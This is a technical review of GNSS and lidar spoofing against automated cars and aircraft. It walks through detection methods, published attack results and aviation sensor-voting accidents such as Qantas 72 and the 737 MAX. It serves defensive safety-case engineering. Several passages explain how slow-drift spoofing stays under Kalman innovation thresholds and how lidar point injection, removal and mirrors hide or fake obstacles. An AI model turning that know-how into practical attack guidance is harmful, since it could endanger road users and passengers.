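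The receiver's clock offers another check. A delay common to all satellites goes entirely into the clock estimate, so RAIM cannot detect it. But the receiver's oscillator drifts smoothly. An oscillator that runs fast by one part in ten million gains 0.1 microseconds a second, so a sudden jump of one microsecond would be suspicious. A false time that changes gradually is harder to tell from ordinary drift. *Real-Time Rejection and Mitigation of Time Synchronization Attacks* (2018) warns that subtler attacks can pass both RAIM and the comparison with predicted values described below.

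### Galileo's signed messages

Galileo's Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) lets a receiver verify that orbit and timing data come from Galileo. The satellites send the authentication data in previously unused parts of the message, according to the EU space agency (EUSPA) page *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA)*. The service became operational on 24 July 2025. It could prevent the worst case described earlier, in which a receiver stores false orbits and uses them hours later, but only for Galileo satellites.

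A receiver needs no secret keys, but Simon (2026) notes in *OSNMA definition, status and future developments* that it must meet additional requirements for time synchronisation. The satellites publish each key after the messages it protects, so a receiver with a badly wrong clock might accept a forgery made with a key that was already public. An aircraft that takes its time only from the satellites needs another clock to rule this out.

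OSNMA protects the contents of the message, but the receiver calculates distance from the time of arrival, so an authentic message that arrives late still gives a false distance. In the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026), the operators say that the service neither prevents spoofing nor protects against jamming. They plan to extend it to GPS navigation data and to add a separate service that authenticates the ranging signal itself. The title of a GPS World article, *Signal authentication is not navigation integrity* (2026), summarizes the remaining problem.

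Trucks are adopting OSNMA before airliners. Since December 2025, every newly registered truck and bus in the EU has needed a tachograph with OSNMA. The International Civil Aviation Organization has begun standardising it for future aircraft, according to Inside GNSS's *Galileo Leads the Way in GNSS Spoofing Protection with OSNMA*. The European group that writes standards for airborne receivers lists the next revision of its main multi-constellation standard as a draft due in June 2027 (EUROCAE, *WG-62*). For now, a safety case for an airliner should treat OSNMA as a future improvement.

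### Sudden jumps and slow drifts

Inertial sensors measure motion without using any outside signal, which makes them a natural check on satellite positions. Navigation systems usually combine the two in a Kalman filter, which predicts the next position from the inertial data and then corrects the prediction with the satellite reading. The difference between the reading *z* and the prediction is called the innovation. In one dimension, the normalised innovation test is

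(*z* − prediction)² / (*P* + *R*) > threshold

*P* is now the variance of the prediction and *R* the variance of the satellite reading. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) gives 3.841 as the usual threshold. A correct reading exceeds it 5% of the time. That rate is acceptable when the filter only skips or partly uses one reading, but far too high for an alarm that stops a car.

Suppose *P* is 5 m² and *R* is 20 m² (again, invented numbers), so their sum is 25 m². If the satellite position jumps by 50 metres, the test gives 50²/25 = 100, and the filter rejects the reading immediately.

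Suppose the false position drifts away from the true one at 0.5 metres per second and the filter receives one reading per second. The filter moves its estimate towards each reading by a fraction *K* = *P*/(*P* + *R*) = 0.2, so the next prediction contains part of the error. The innovation grows until each correction equals the drift between readings, then settles at 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 metres. The test statistic is then 2.5²/25 = 0.25, far below the threshold, however long the drift continues. The estimate is 28 metres from the true position after one minute and 298 metres from it after ten.

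A position calculated only from inertial sensors would not follow the false satellite signal, but a gap between the inertial and satellite positions that grows by half a metre per second, or about one nautical mile per hour, looks much like ordinary inertial drift.

The filter can detect smaller errors by averaging innovations over time, because noise tends to cancel while a steady error remains. In the example, the average of 100 readings has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, so an offset of 2.5 metres would stand out. But by then the false position has moved 50 metres. Clements and colleagues cite an earlier test of this kind that took 15 seconds to detect a drift of 5 metres a second, or 75 metres of movement. They consider that unacceptably slow for an automated car, which may need to know its sideways position to within 10 cm on local streets.

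### When fusion follows the false sensor

Automated cars often combine satellite and inertial data with lidar scans, which they match to a stored map. As Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue in *SoK* about sensor attacks in general, spoofing matters only if its effect persists after this sensor fusion and changes how the car moves. Many engineers believed that fusion would defeat GPS spoofing. In 2020, Shen and colleagues tested that belief on localisation software from Baidu's Apollo system, which was already providing self-driving taxi services in China.

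Apollo's software used a Kalman filter to combine one GPS reading and five lidar positions per second. The researchers searched for the largest sideways error that ten seconds of false GPS could cause. On a recording from a real car in California, 71% of these worst cases stayed below 50 cm, less than the roughly 90 cm needed to leave a local road. In artificial data without sensor noise, the error never exceeded 8 cm. Fusion helped because the innovation test limited each false reading and the lidar quickly corrected the remaining error.

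In 14% of the worst cases from the real recording, however, the error passed 2 metres and grew exponentially. This happened when the filter was less certain of its position and the lidar reported greater uncertainty, so the filter gave more weight to GPS. As the estimate moved towards the false position, it moved further from the correct lidar readings. Eventually the innovation test, which is meant to remove false readings, rejected the correct lidar readings as outliers. Shen and colleagues call this the take-over effect.

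They then built an attack that exploited such periods and tested it on recordings from six drives. With the best settings for each drive, it took the car off the road within two minutes in at least 97% of attempts and onto the wrong side in at least 91.3%. When the researchers chose the settings beforehand, average success fell to 84.2% and 80.7%. These figures are historical results for one software design and depend on a capable attacker who can follow the car and track its position accurately. The take-over effect is more general, because any filter that tests readings by their distance from its own estimate can reject correct ones once that estimate is wrong.

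### Lane markings and bumps in the road

A camera that sees lane markings can measure sideways error without satellites. Shen, Luo and colleagues, in *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving*, a paper from 2023, used this in a defence called LD3. It compares the car's distance from the lane centre according to the fused position with the distance according to the camera. It then keeps a running total,

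new total = max(0, old total + |difference| − allowance)

and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. With an allowance of 0.6 metres and a threshold of 2 metres (invented values), a steady difference of 0.8 metres would reach the threshold after ten comparisons, while differences below 0.6 metres would bring the total back towards zero. Small but persistent errors therefore build up, which the single-reading innovation test does not allow.

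The researchers tested LD3 on 562 attack traces from recordings of real drives. Without a defence, the attack succeeded more than 98% of the time. LD3 detected every attack and raised no false alarms, and the average sideways error at detection was below half a metre. A method that compared GPS with a model of the car's motion did only slightly better than guessing.

More than 75% of attacks on one set of motorway traces still succeeded after detection when the car braked hard but kept relying on its estimated position. LD3 instead combined the camera and the fused position, giving less weight to whichever implied the larger sideways error, and every car stopped within its lane. In a car park, a real test vehicle travelling at up to 4 metres a second also stopped safely when false positions were injected into its software.

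The perfect scores are encouraging but should be treated with some caution. Even 562 independent successes would be consistent with a true miss rate of about 0.5%, and these traces came from only four sets of recordings. The researchers also calculated the camera's output during attacks by adjusting its output from normal driving. LD3 needs visible lane markings, and its designers acknowledge that simultaneous attacks on the camera and the fused position could in theory defeat it.

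The test by Clements and colleagues detects forged signals using bumps in the road. A receiver can measure the phase of a satellite's radio wave, which is about 19 cm long, to within millimetres. The number of whole waves between the receiver and the satellite is unknown, but the receiver can still track small movements precisely. When a car hits a bump, its antenna rises a few centimetres, and a cheap inertial sensor registers the same movement. A forger cannot predict this movement, so the forged phase does not match the inertial data. The test adds up these mismatches over two seconds.

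The researchers made detection difficult by replacing the satellite measurements in recordings from Austin, Texas, with false ones that fitted the satellite geometry and contained no trace of the true signals. The subtlest of three attacks moved the position by half a metre in ten seconds. The test detected all three attacks within one second with an industrial-grade inertial sensor and within two seconds with a consumer-grade one.

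That result comes from one scenario in a moderately built-up area. Among tall buildings, reflections make the normal disagreements larger, so the test needs a higher threshold. At that threshold, the industrial sensor would have missed the subtlest attack and the consumer sensor would have caught only the most obvious one. The method also needs measurements from a trustworthy reference receiver and a type of position estimator that no commercial passenger car had in 2022.

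### Recent detectors and their false alarms

Recent work relies more on machine learning. In *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Sabir, Pang and Ashraf (2026) address slow drifts by tracking how the gap between satellite-reported motion and vehicle motion changes over time. Their neural network had the best scores of the time-based models they compared on two of three real driving datasets, with F1 values of 0.9535 and 0.9777. F1 combines the share of attacks detected with the share of alarms that are correct.

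A detector's F1 score does not determine how often it would disturb normal driving, because the false alarm rate also depends on the mix of true and false readings in the test data. Suppose precision and recall are both 0.9777. If the test data contain equal numbers of true and false readings, the detector rejects about 2.2% of true readings, or 80 an hour at one reading a second. If the data contain nine true readings for every false one, it rejects about 9 true readings an hour. *Advanced RAIM* describes an aviation design that allows 4 false alerts in a million 15-second periods, or one in about 43 days of continuous operation. Road vehicles may not need the same limit, but a safety case needs a false alarm rate per hour or per kilometre of ordinary driving.

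A false-alarm rate of zero can also mislead. *GPS Spoofing Attack Detection in Autonomous Vehicles Using Adaptive DBSCAN* (2025) sets its thresholds at the largest errors observed between GPS and the vehicle's own sensors. Clements and colleagues likewise used the largest disagreement in their unspoofed recordings. A threshold chosen this way produces no false alarms on the data used to set it. If engineers set it from 100 similar drives, there is still about a 1% chance that the next normal drive will exceed it.

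Testing a detector in new places gives better evidence that it works. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) describes a model that uses a front camera, speed, acceleration and turning rate to identify what the car is doing, then compares this with the movement implied by its satellite position. The researchers tested it on separate data from public roads in Tuscaloosa, Alabama, to which they added false turns, frozen positions and slow drifts while the car was stationary. To save computing time, the model runs only when the vehicle's sensors indicate a possible change of manoeuvre. This approach is suited to detecting false turns and stops, but a gradual sideways drift on a straight road might not trigger the check.

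## False and missing lidar returns in road vehicles

An automated car that stops using its satellite position relies more on lidar, which helps it locate itself on the map and detect obstacles. Lidar readings can also be false, either because someone has sent fake laser pulses to the sensor or because the lidar's own pulses have returned by an indirect path.

### What changes in the point cloud

*Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2020) describes each point in a lidar scan as three coordinates and an intensity, the strength of the returning light. An attacker can add false points or remove real ones. If either change affects enough of the scan, the car may misjudge its own position when it matches the scan to its map or to earlier scans.

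Adding false points to a lidar scan can also remove real ones. If the lidar keeps only one return per pulse, a false return replaces the true one, so a phantom wall 10 metres ahead can remove a pedestrian 15 metres ahead from the scan.

Some attacks replace the real points with random ones. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) calls this jamming and describes the false points as statistically indistinguishable from real ones, judging from the point cloud alone. A whole sector of scattered points still looks abnormal, but ordinary preprocessing easily filters out such noise, as Nagata, Koide and colleagues note in *SLAMSpoof* (2025). This leaves the sector empty, and a car that treats an empty sector as clear road will miss anyone standing there.

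*Seeing is Deceiving* (Yahia, Alla and colleagues, 2025) shows that a mirror can mislead a lidar without any forged light. If the mirror deflects the pulses that would have hit a traffic cone, the cone disappears from the scan. If a deflected pulse hits another surface and returns by the same route, the lidar calculates the distance as though the light had travelled in a straight line. A mirror 6 metres away and a wall 4 metres from the mirror therefore produce a phantom surface 10 metres away, behind the mirror. Windows, wet roads and glossy car bodies also reflect light this way, so some false points occur without an attack.

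### From false points to braking, collision or drift

After the perception software lists the objects in a scan, a tracker links them across scans, a prediction stage estimates where each will go, and the planner chooses a path. An error may shrink or grow at any of these stages.

A phantom usually has to last for several scans and appear close to the car's path to make the car brake hard. Zhang and colleagues consider phantoms closer than 5 metres difficult to produce against modern lidars and robust detectors, because a real object that close returns so many points. A car 5 metres away returns roughly 16 times as many as the same car at 20 metres. A more distant phantom may still be enough if it appears to move. The tracker assigns it a speed, the prediction stage extends its path in front of the car, and the planner brakes to avoid a collision.

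A missing object leads to a collision only if it stays missing long enough. Trackers normally keep an object for a short time after the detector loses it. Suppose, for illustration, that a tracker drops an object after five consecutive scans without a detection. If an attack hides a pedestrian in half of all scans, independently each time, the chance that the pedestrian is hidden in all of any given five scans is about 3%. If the attack works in 90% of scans, the chance is about 59%.

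The car's distance from the pedestrian also matters. A car travelling at 50 km/h that takes half a second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² stops in 23 metres, so it can still stop for a pedestrian who reappears in the scan at 30 metres. A high removal rate is weak evidence of danger if the attack only succeeded at distances greater than the car's stopping distance.

If the scan as a whole gives the car the wrong position, the car may steer out of its lane while its software reports that it is in the centre. Nagata and colleagues cite 29 cm on local roads and 74 cm on motorways as the errors at which a car touches the lane line. A position error also shifts every other road user on the car's map. When Zhang and colleagues added an error of less than a metre to recorded data, the prediction software wrongly showed another vehicle accelerating towards the car.

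### From indoor tests to moving vehicles

Cao and colleagues attacked lidar perception based on machine learning in 2019, using a basic indoor test and a simulation with Baidu's Apollo driving software, according to a comparison by Yahia and colleagues. Sun and colleagues did the same in 2020, using recorded driving data and an indoor test of a Velodyne lidar. Early attacks added only a few hundred points to a scan.

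*You Can't See Me* (Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues, 2022) examines the removal of real objects from lidar data. In the first tests, done indoors, genuine points disappeared in all three of the lidar's modes for reporting returns, so switching modes would not have helped. But an indoor sensor is far easier to target than one on a moving car, and before 2024, tests on moving vehicles had gone no faster than about 5 km/h.

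In 2024, Sato and colleagues tested attacks on newer lidars. According to a summary by Nagata and colleagues, one attack controlled 99% of the points across an 83-degree sector (about 7,000 points), and another removed nearly every point across 80 degrees. Ten metres ahead of the car, an 80-degree sector is about 17 metres wide, enough to cover a four-lane road.

Sato, Suzuki and colleagues next set out to test attacks on moving vehicles at high speed and long distance in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025). For the removal tests, they drove a real vehicle equipped with Autoware, an open-source driving system, at 5 km/h to avoid damaging the site, a private road that they used only at night. A car at that speed needs very little distance to stop.

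*SLAMSpoof* examined attacks on localisation. In an outdoor test, Nagata and colleagues shifted a moving ground vehicle's estimated position by several metres. Their simulations had suggested that adding points would do more harm than removing them, but removing points did more harm in the outdoor test because they could add points to only 8 to 10 of the lidar's 32 layers. The vehicle located itself by lidar alone, whereas many automated cars also use inertial and satellite data.

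In the simulations, an attack from a random position caused an average error of roughly 1 metre, while one from a carefully chosen position caused 11 to 14 metres. An average over random positions would therefore badly understate the danger from an attacker who studies the route.

Scan matching usually works well near buildings because it has many distinct shapes to compare. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) tried to defeat it even there, using false points that changed from scan to scan. In simulations based on recorded campus drives, 87.2% of attacks caused a position error of at least 3 metres, compared with 22.8% for an older method. *SLAMSpoof* had suggested using inertial data as a defence, but two of the three localisation programs in the newer study already combined inertial data with lidar.

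The newer study reports a success rate of nearly 100% with a real sensor rig indoors. The researchers processed each recording 100 times with different random starting values. This shows that the result did not depend on a particular starting value, but the runs were not 100 separate physical attacks.

Yahia and colleagues tested the effect of false lidar points on a real car, a Kia Soul running Autoware. The detector labelled the densest set of false points a vehicle with 74% confidence, and the planner stopped the car. In another test, with the car parked, a mirror hid a traffic cone 4 metres ahead. The deflected pulses produced what looked like ordinary ground, so the software marked the cone's position as free space. A check for gaps in the scan would not have detected the error.

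| Test | Lidar and setting | Vehicle | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points removed (*SLAMSpoof*) | Velodyne VLP-32c, outdoors, attacker within 50 m | Moving ground vehicle | Position errors of 4.2 to 8.4 m |
| Points added (*SLAMSpoof*) | The same | The same | Position errors of 2.8 to 4.8 m |
| Phantom object (Yahia and colleagues) | Ouster OS1-128, closed car park | Car at 8 km/h | Car stopped in every successful attack |
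| Hidden cone (Yahia and colleagues) | The same | Parked car | Cone missing in every arrangement tested |
| Rear-end crash (Yahia and colleagues) | CARLA driving simulator | Simulated car at just over 25 km/h | Crash in all three arrangements tested |
| Changing false points (*D-SLAMSpoof*) | Recorded campus drives with points added in software | Simulation | Error of at least 3 m in 87.2% of attacks |
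| Changing false points (*D-SLAMSpoof*) | Velodyne VLP-16, indoors | Moving sensor rig | Error of at least 3 m in nearly 100% of software runs |

These are all researchers' own tests, not hostile attacks on public traffic, so they provide no attack rate for a safety case.

### Whether a misled detector leads to a crash

Zhang and colleagues reviewed 121 papers on sensor attacks and drew a graph for each, showing the steps from the false reading to a physical effect and the conditions for each step. Of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation, researchers had tested only 4 on systems with sensor fusion. This is a serious gap because a pedestrian missing from the lidar scan may still be visible to the camera, so a high success rate against a lidar detector alone is weak evidence that an attack would work on a car with several kinds of sensor.

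An attack's effect also depends on the rest of the driving software. Apollo smooths the paths of tracked objects and may skip prediction for those that barely move. One published attack made the prediction software predict that a parked car would move off, but Zhang and colleagues point out that it would fail against Apollo, which would not predict any movement for that car. Testing an attack on a simplified chain of detector, tracker and predictor can therefore make it look more dangerous than it is.

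Simplified tests can also miss dangers. Zhang and colleagues made a nearby car's label switch to "motorcycle" for half a second in recorded data. The tracker discarded the car's history and started again, leaving too little data to predict the car's movement. In another test, they delayed the lidar data by one second, and a detector that combined lidar and camera data missed a vehicle 10 metres ahead. Sensor fusion can therefore fail when genuine lidar points arrive late. No real car braked or crashed in these experiments, which were meant to show what might be possible.

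The graphs are better at identifying the conditions for a crash than at estimating its probability. Fifteen specialists each reviewed a graph of a paper they had written or knew well. At least 90% rated the graphs correct or largely correct on each measure, but only 53% approved of how they handled uncertainty. The survey leaves out cars in which a single neural network turns sensor data directly into driving decisions, so its findings may not apply to them.

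In the mirror study's simulation, the first car braked for a phantom and stopped from just over 25 km/h in about a second. A following car that brakes equally hard one second later needs a gap of about 7 metres to avoid a collision. The simulated follower used basic car-following software and hit the first car every time, but a more distant or more alert follower might have stopped. The real tests are good evidence that a phantom can cause a needless stop at low speed, but whether that stop causes a crash depends on the traffic. There is even less evidence for collisions with hidden objects.

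### Randomised and coded pulses

A lidar can make false returns harder to forge by varying the time between its pulses. If it shifts a pulse by 100 nanoseconds, a false return timed for the usual schedule appears 15 metres from its intended place. Over many pulses, the false points scatter instead of forming a solid surface. Other lidars give each pulse a recognisable pattern, often called a fingerprint, and reject returns that do not match it. Both methods work only if an attacker cannot learn the timing or pattern and copy it in time.

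*A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) describes a lidar chip that uses such a fingerprint. The researchers attacked a prototype while it measured the distance to a pedestrian 40 metres away. During the attack, 73% of measurements succeeded with the fingerprint and none succeeded without it. When there was no attack, every measurement succeeded with or without the fingerprint, so the check rejected no true readings in that test.

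This was a proof of concept with one target, and the researchers applied the fingerprint afterwards to recorded data. The remaining 27% of measurements show that rejecting a false return does not necessarily recover the true one. An attacker who wants to hide an object may only need to stop the lidar from reading its real echo.

In 2025, Sato and colleagues designed a removal attack that can work even against recent lidars with pulse fingerprinting. *Neural Reconstruction* concludes that existing countermeasures cannot prevent serious failures such as missing a pedestrian. It proposes recovering the scene from the full waveform, a record of how the light reaching the detector changes over time, but many commercial lidars do not make that record available.

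Coded pulses offer little protection against mirrors. The light a mirror reflects comes from the car's own lidar, so it carries the correct code even though its path is misleading.

### Occlusion, shadows and consistency over time

Solid objects block light, so a real object leaves an empty area behind it in the scan. Suppose a lidar 2 metres above a flat road detects a car-shaped object 1.5 metres tall and 10 metres away. If solid, the object would hide the ground behind it as far as 40 metres from the lidar. If the scan contains ground points in that area, the light must have passed through the object.

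CARLO, a defence that Sun and colleagues proposed in 2020, checks whether a detected object blocks the laser as a solid object would. A later method, Shadow-Catcher, checks for a shadow, a region behind the object with few or no lidar returns. These checks suit sparse forgeries, which leave many real points in the background. They may miss an attack that controls 99% of the points in a wide sector, because too few background points remain. Real objects can also fail the checks, since light passes through wire fences and between leaves, so a developer would need to measure how often the checks delete real obstacles.

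Checks across successive scans look for points or objects that flicker, jump or move in impossible ways. They rely on a spoofed object being less steady than a real one, which is often true because the attacker has to follow a moving sensor. A spoofed object that lasts for many scans may pass. The checks also take time, and at ten scans a second, a car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 4 metres while it waits for three scans. Waiting may prevent needless braking, but it also delays the response to a real pedestrian.

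*MirrorGuard* (2026) presents a software filter that removes a mirror's phantom points from the scan before the car acts on them. Autoware's tracker kept a phantom on the car's path in 41 of 85 scans without the filter and in one with it. None of the test drives that used the filter against the reference attack ended in a phantom stop or a rear-end collision. A safety case would also need to show how many real points the filter deletes near windows and wet roads, because missing a real obstacle can be worse than stopping needlessly.

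An independent sensor can expose false points too. When Yahia and colleagues added a thermal camera, the mirror that hid the cone showed up as a cool rectangle on the warmer road.

### Checking lidar against inertial sensors

Checks designed for object detection do not necessarily protect localisation. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata and colleagues therefore propose a separate defence called ISD-SLAM. SLAM stands for simultaneous localisation and mapping, in which a vehicle builds a map while working out its position on it. ISD-SLAM compares the movement implied by the lidar with the movement measured by inertial sensors and wheel rotation, which false lidar points cannot affect directly. It calculates

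*D* = *w*₁ × direction error + *w*₂ × speed error

where *w*₁ and *w*₂ set the importance of each error. If *D* exceeds a threshold, the system discards the lidar position and continues from the last trusted one using inertial data. It restarts the lidar localisation when the attack ends and joins the new path to the old one.

The researchers set the detector's weights and threshold on one simulated course and tested it on others. There, 96% of its alarms were correct and it detected 97% of attacks. As with the satellite detectors, these scores do not give a false-alarm rate for normal driving. If half the test samples were under attack, the scores would imply about 24 false alarms per minute of normal driving at ten samples a second.

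ISD-SLAM suppressed the sudden position errors in these simulations. A slow drift would be harder to detect, as with false satellite positions. Nagata and colleagues add that the weights are hard to set when the route is not known in advance. This matters less for a shuttle bus on a fixed route than for a taxi.

Inertial navigation can replace lidar only briefly if the car has to stay in its lane. If the measured heading is wrong by half a degree when the car switches over, the car will be 29 cm to one side after 33 metres, which is enough to touch the lane line by the figure given earlier. At 50 km/h, that takes about 2.4 seconds. After detecting the attack, the car therefore has only a short time to slow down or find another position source, and the safety case has to show that this is long enough.

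### Whether to design for a remote threat

There are good reasons to expect skilled laser attacks on cars to be rare. An attacker has to hit a small sensor on a moving vehicle and sustain the effect over many scans, often with limited knowledge of the car's software. Fog, heavy rain, newer lidars and sensor fusion all make this harder. Stepping in front of an automated car is an easier way to make it stop. Zhang and colleagues found that many published attacks succeed only if several favourable conditions hold at once, which gives this argument some support.

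The difficulty of an attack is an uncertain basis for a safety case because it can change after the car goes on sale. Within a few years, published attacks went from adding a few hundred false points indoors to controlling lidar readings across most of the road ahead, and Sato and colleagues have adapted one to work on lidars with fingerprinting. If every car in a fleet uses the same lidar and software, an attack that works on one may work on all of them.

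Mirror attacks make the threat even harder to dismiss as remote, because they require no electronics or access to the car's software. Ordinary reflective surfaces can produce similar errors, so developers have to deal with false and missing lidar points even if no one ever attacks the car.

The safety case can set limits on the effect of attacks without guessing how often they will occur. For each speed, it can state how much of the scan could be false or missing, and for how long, before the car can no longer avoid a collision. In the earlier example, a car at 50 km/h must detect a hidden pedestrian at least 23 metres away. At 30 km/h, with the same reaction time and braking, 10 metres is enough.

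## Choosing between sensors that disagree

Two sensors can each pass their own checks and still contradict each other. The vehicle then has to choose one reading, combine the two, or stop using both. Aircraft designers have dealt with this problem for decades, and accident reports show how their solutions can fail.

### Two sensors, three sensors and a model

The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, and the wing stalls if this angle becomes too large. Suppose two sensors measure it as 2° and 12°. Comparing the readings shows that at least one is wrong, but not which one, and their average, 7°, matches neither. Without further information, the safest response is often to switch off the function that uses the reading.

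If a third sensor reads 2.4°, the computer can take the middle value, 2.4°. The faulty sensor could read 90° instead of 12° without changing the result. As long as two of the three sensors are working correctly, the middle value is one of their readings or lies between them. For yes-or-no signals, such as whether the landing gear is down, a majority vote does the same job.

A computer can also use a model of how the aircraft moves to compare different kinds of sensor, much like the comparison of satellite and inertial positions described earlier. In still air with the wings level, the angle of attack equals the pitch of the nose minus the angle of climb. An aircraft flying at 240 metres per second and climbing at 4.2 metres per second has a climb angle of 1°. If its gyroscopes show the nose 3.3° above the horizon, the angle of attack should be 2.3°, so the sensor that reads 12° is probably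 wrong. But an updraught of 4 metres per second would add about 1° to the true angle, so the computer has to allow some disagreement and will miss small faults.

### What a common cause does to a vote

Suppose each of three sensors gives a false reading with probability *p* in any hour. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong is

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 3*p*² − 2*p*³

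With *p* at 1 in 10,000, this is about 3 in 100 million. This estimate is slightly pessimistic because two independent errors may not agree.

Now suppose that a share β of each sensor's failures comes from a common cause that affects all three. The chance of losing the vote becomes approximately

β*p* + 3((1 − β)*p*)²

If β is 1%, the common-cause term is 1 in a million and the independent term is still about 3 in 100 million. The common cause therefore accounts for about 97% of the risk, but only 1% of each sensor's failures.

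| Scheme and outcome, per hour | Independent failures | 1% from a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor: system uses a false reading | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Two sensors, off if they disagree: function lost | 2 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 |
| Two sensors, off if they disagree: system uses a false reading | at most 1 in 100 million | about 1 in a million |
| Vote of three: at least two sensors wrong | 3 in 100 million | about 1 in a million |

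Making each sensor ten times more reliable cuts the independent term by a factor of 100 but the common-cause term by only 10. Adding two more identical sensors does not reduce the common-cause term. The independent term would dominate only if β were below about 0.03%, and service records alone could support that claim only after about 10,000 sensor failures, none of them shared. Spoofing is worse because sensors that accept the same forged signal all fail together. For a safety case that relies on a vote, evidence about what the sensors share is therefore more important than better sensors.

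### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet when one of its three air data units began sending brief spikes of false data. Two minutes later, the flight control computers pushed the nose down. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and 9 of the 12 crew were injured, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011).

The computers used the middle value for most measurements, but not for angle of attack. The full ATSB report explains that one sensor was on the left of the fuselage and the other two were close together on the right. When the aircraft flew slightly sideways, both right-hand sensors could be wrong by a similar amount and outvote the left one. Airbus therefore averaged the left sensor with one from the right, and used the middle of all three values only to screen out errors:

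1. If either averaged sensor strayed too far from the middle value, the computers used the last good average for 1.2 seconds.
2. If the deviation lasted more than one second, they rejected that air data unit for the rest of the flight.
3. At the end of the 1.2 seconds, they accepted the current average without checking it against the middle value or limiting how far it could jump.

On flight 72, a spike too short to cause rejection started the 1.2-second hold, and another spike was present when the hold ended. In the manufacturer's simulation of the event, the computers averaged a false 50.6° with a correct 2.3° and acted on 26°. Two functions meant to correct a high angle of attack then moved the elevators by a combined 10°. The pilots' sidesticks had no effect on the aircraft's pitch for about 1.8 seconds.

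A simple middle-value vote would have ignored these spikes. But comparing three sensors had already failed on an A340 test flight in December 1991, when the two right-hand sensors temporarily gave false readings and the computers rejected the correct left-hand sensor. Airbus added the 1.2-second hold when it redesigned the algorithm to solve that problem, but neither the old version nor the new one could handle both situations.

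Having several computers did not help either. After the first dive, internal checks found small timing differences and passed control to another computer, which ran the same algorithm on the same air data. Less than three minutes later, it commanded a second, milder dive.

Airbus's safety assessment had identified the danger of two units being wrong at once, but not of repeated spikes from one unit. The manufacturer told investigators that testing every combination of inputs was impractical. ATSB found no other dive caused by the flaw in more than 28 million flight hours. Airbus has since redesigned the algorithm so that false data from any one unit cannot affect it, according to ATSB (2011).

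### Two frozen sensors over the Mediterranean

The assessment had put the chance of two air data units giving false angles together at less than one in a billion per flight hour. Seven weeks after the Qantas accident, two angle-of-attack sensors failed together on another Airbus model, an A320 operated by XL Airways Germany as flight 888T. *Information Sheet I* from BEA, the French accident investigation agency, describes a check flight from Perpignan before the aircraft returned to its owner. Sensors 1 and 2 stopped moving at 32,000 feet and stayed in the same position for the rest of the flight. After about an hour, the aircraft returned to the Perpignan area, where the crew tested the function that prevents a stall. They lost control and crashed into the sea, killing all seven people on board.

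According to Flight Safety Foundation, investigators traced the common cause to someone rinsing the aircraft without properly shielding the sensors. Water entered at least two of the three and later froze. A passage from the final report, reposted in a pilots' forum thread by RegDep, ChristiaanJ and Huck (2010), gives identical values for the two blocked sensors. Two frozen sensors that agree will outvote a third that still moves, so the stall protection receives a false angle of attack even if the voting software works correctly.

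The one-in-a-billion estimate for the A330 and A340 used failure analyses from the makers of the air data units. Such analyses can easily leave out washing an aircraft, because it is not a failure of an air data unit. A model could have exposed the fault, since the true angle of attack changes as an aircraft slows and descends, while the frozen sensors showed no change for the rest of the flight. The sensors were not the only cause, as the crew also carried out the test at a relatively low altitude and had no training for such flights.

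### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but its MCAS function, which could push the nose down automatically, used only one at a time. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, the left sensor read about 21° higher than the right, according to the Indonesian investigators' final report in 2019. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the plane crashed, killing 189 people. In March 2019, another false reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which also crashed, killing 157 people.

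Comparing the two sensors would have revealed a difference this large, though not which sensor was right. For MCAS, detecting the conflict is enough, because losing the function is much less dangerous than having it act on a false angle. Boeing's revised software compares both sensors and disables MCAS if they differ by more than 5.5°. As the table above shows, this makes it about twice as likely that a sensor fault will disable the function, but far less likely that a false reading will trigger it. European regulators also asked for a third value, calculated from other sensors, which would allow the aircraft to identify which of the two sensors was wrong. Boeing agreed to develop it.

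### When the label keeps changing

Sensor data can also conflict over time. In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The vehicle's software then switched between labelling her a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path.

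Those earlier positions matter because a single scan doesn't show where someone is going. Suppose each measured position has a random error of 20 cm and the sensor scans ten times a second (invented figures). A speed calculated from two scans has a typical error of 2.8 metres per second, twice normal walking speed. After a full second of scans, the error falls to about 0.2 metres per second. Software that discards the track goes back to the larger error.

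The vehicle was travelling at about 44 mph, so it was about 110 metres away when it first detected Herzberg. With a reaction time of half a second and braking at 6 m/s², it could have stopped in about 42 metres. The software recognised an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact, when less than 25 metres remained, and Uber's design held back emergency braking for another second. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the safety operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and it also criticised Uber's safety management. The software had discarded good position data because it kept changing its classification of Herzberg, although no sensor had failed or been spoofed.

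### Early, late and track-level fusion

Automated cars can combine sensor data at several stages. Early fusion combines the data before the software detects objects, for example by adding colours from the camera to lidar points. Late fusion detects objects separately in the camera and lidar data, then matches the detections. Track-level fusion tracks the objects from each sensor over time, then combines the tracks.

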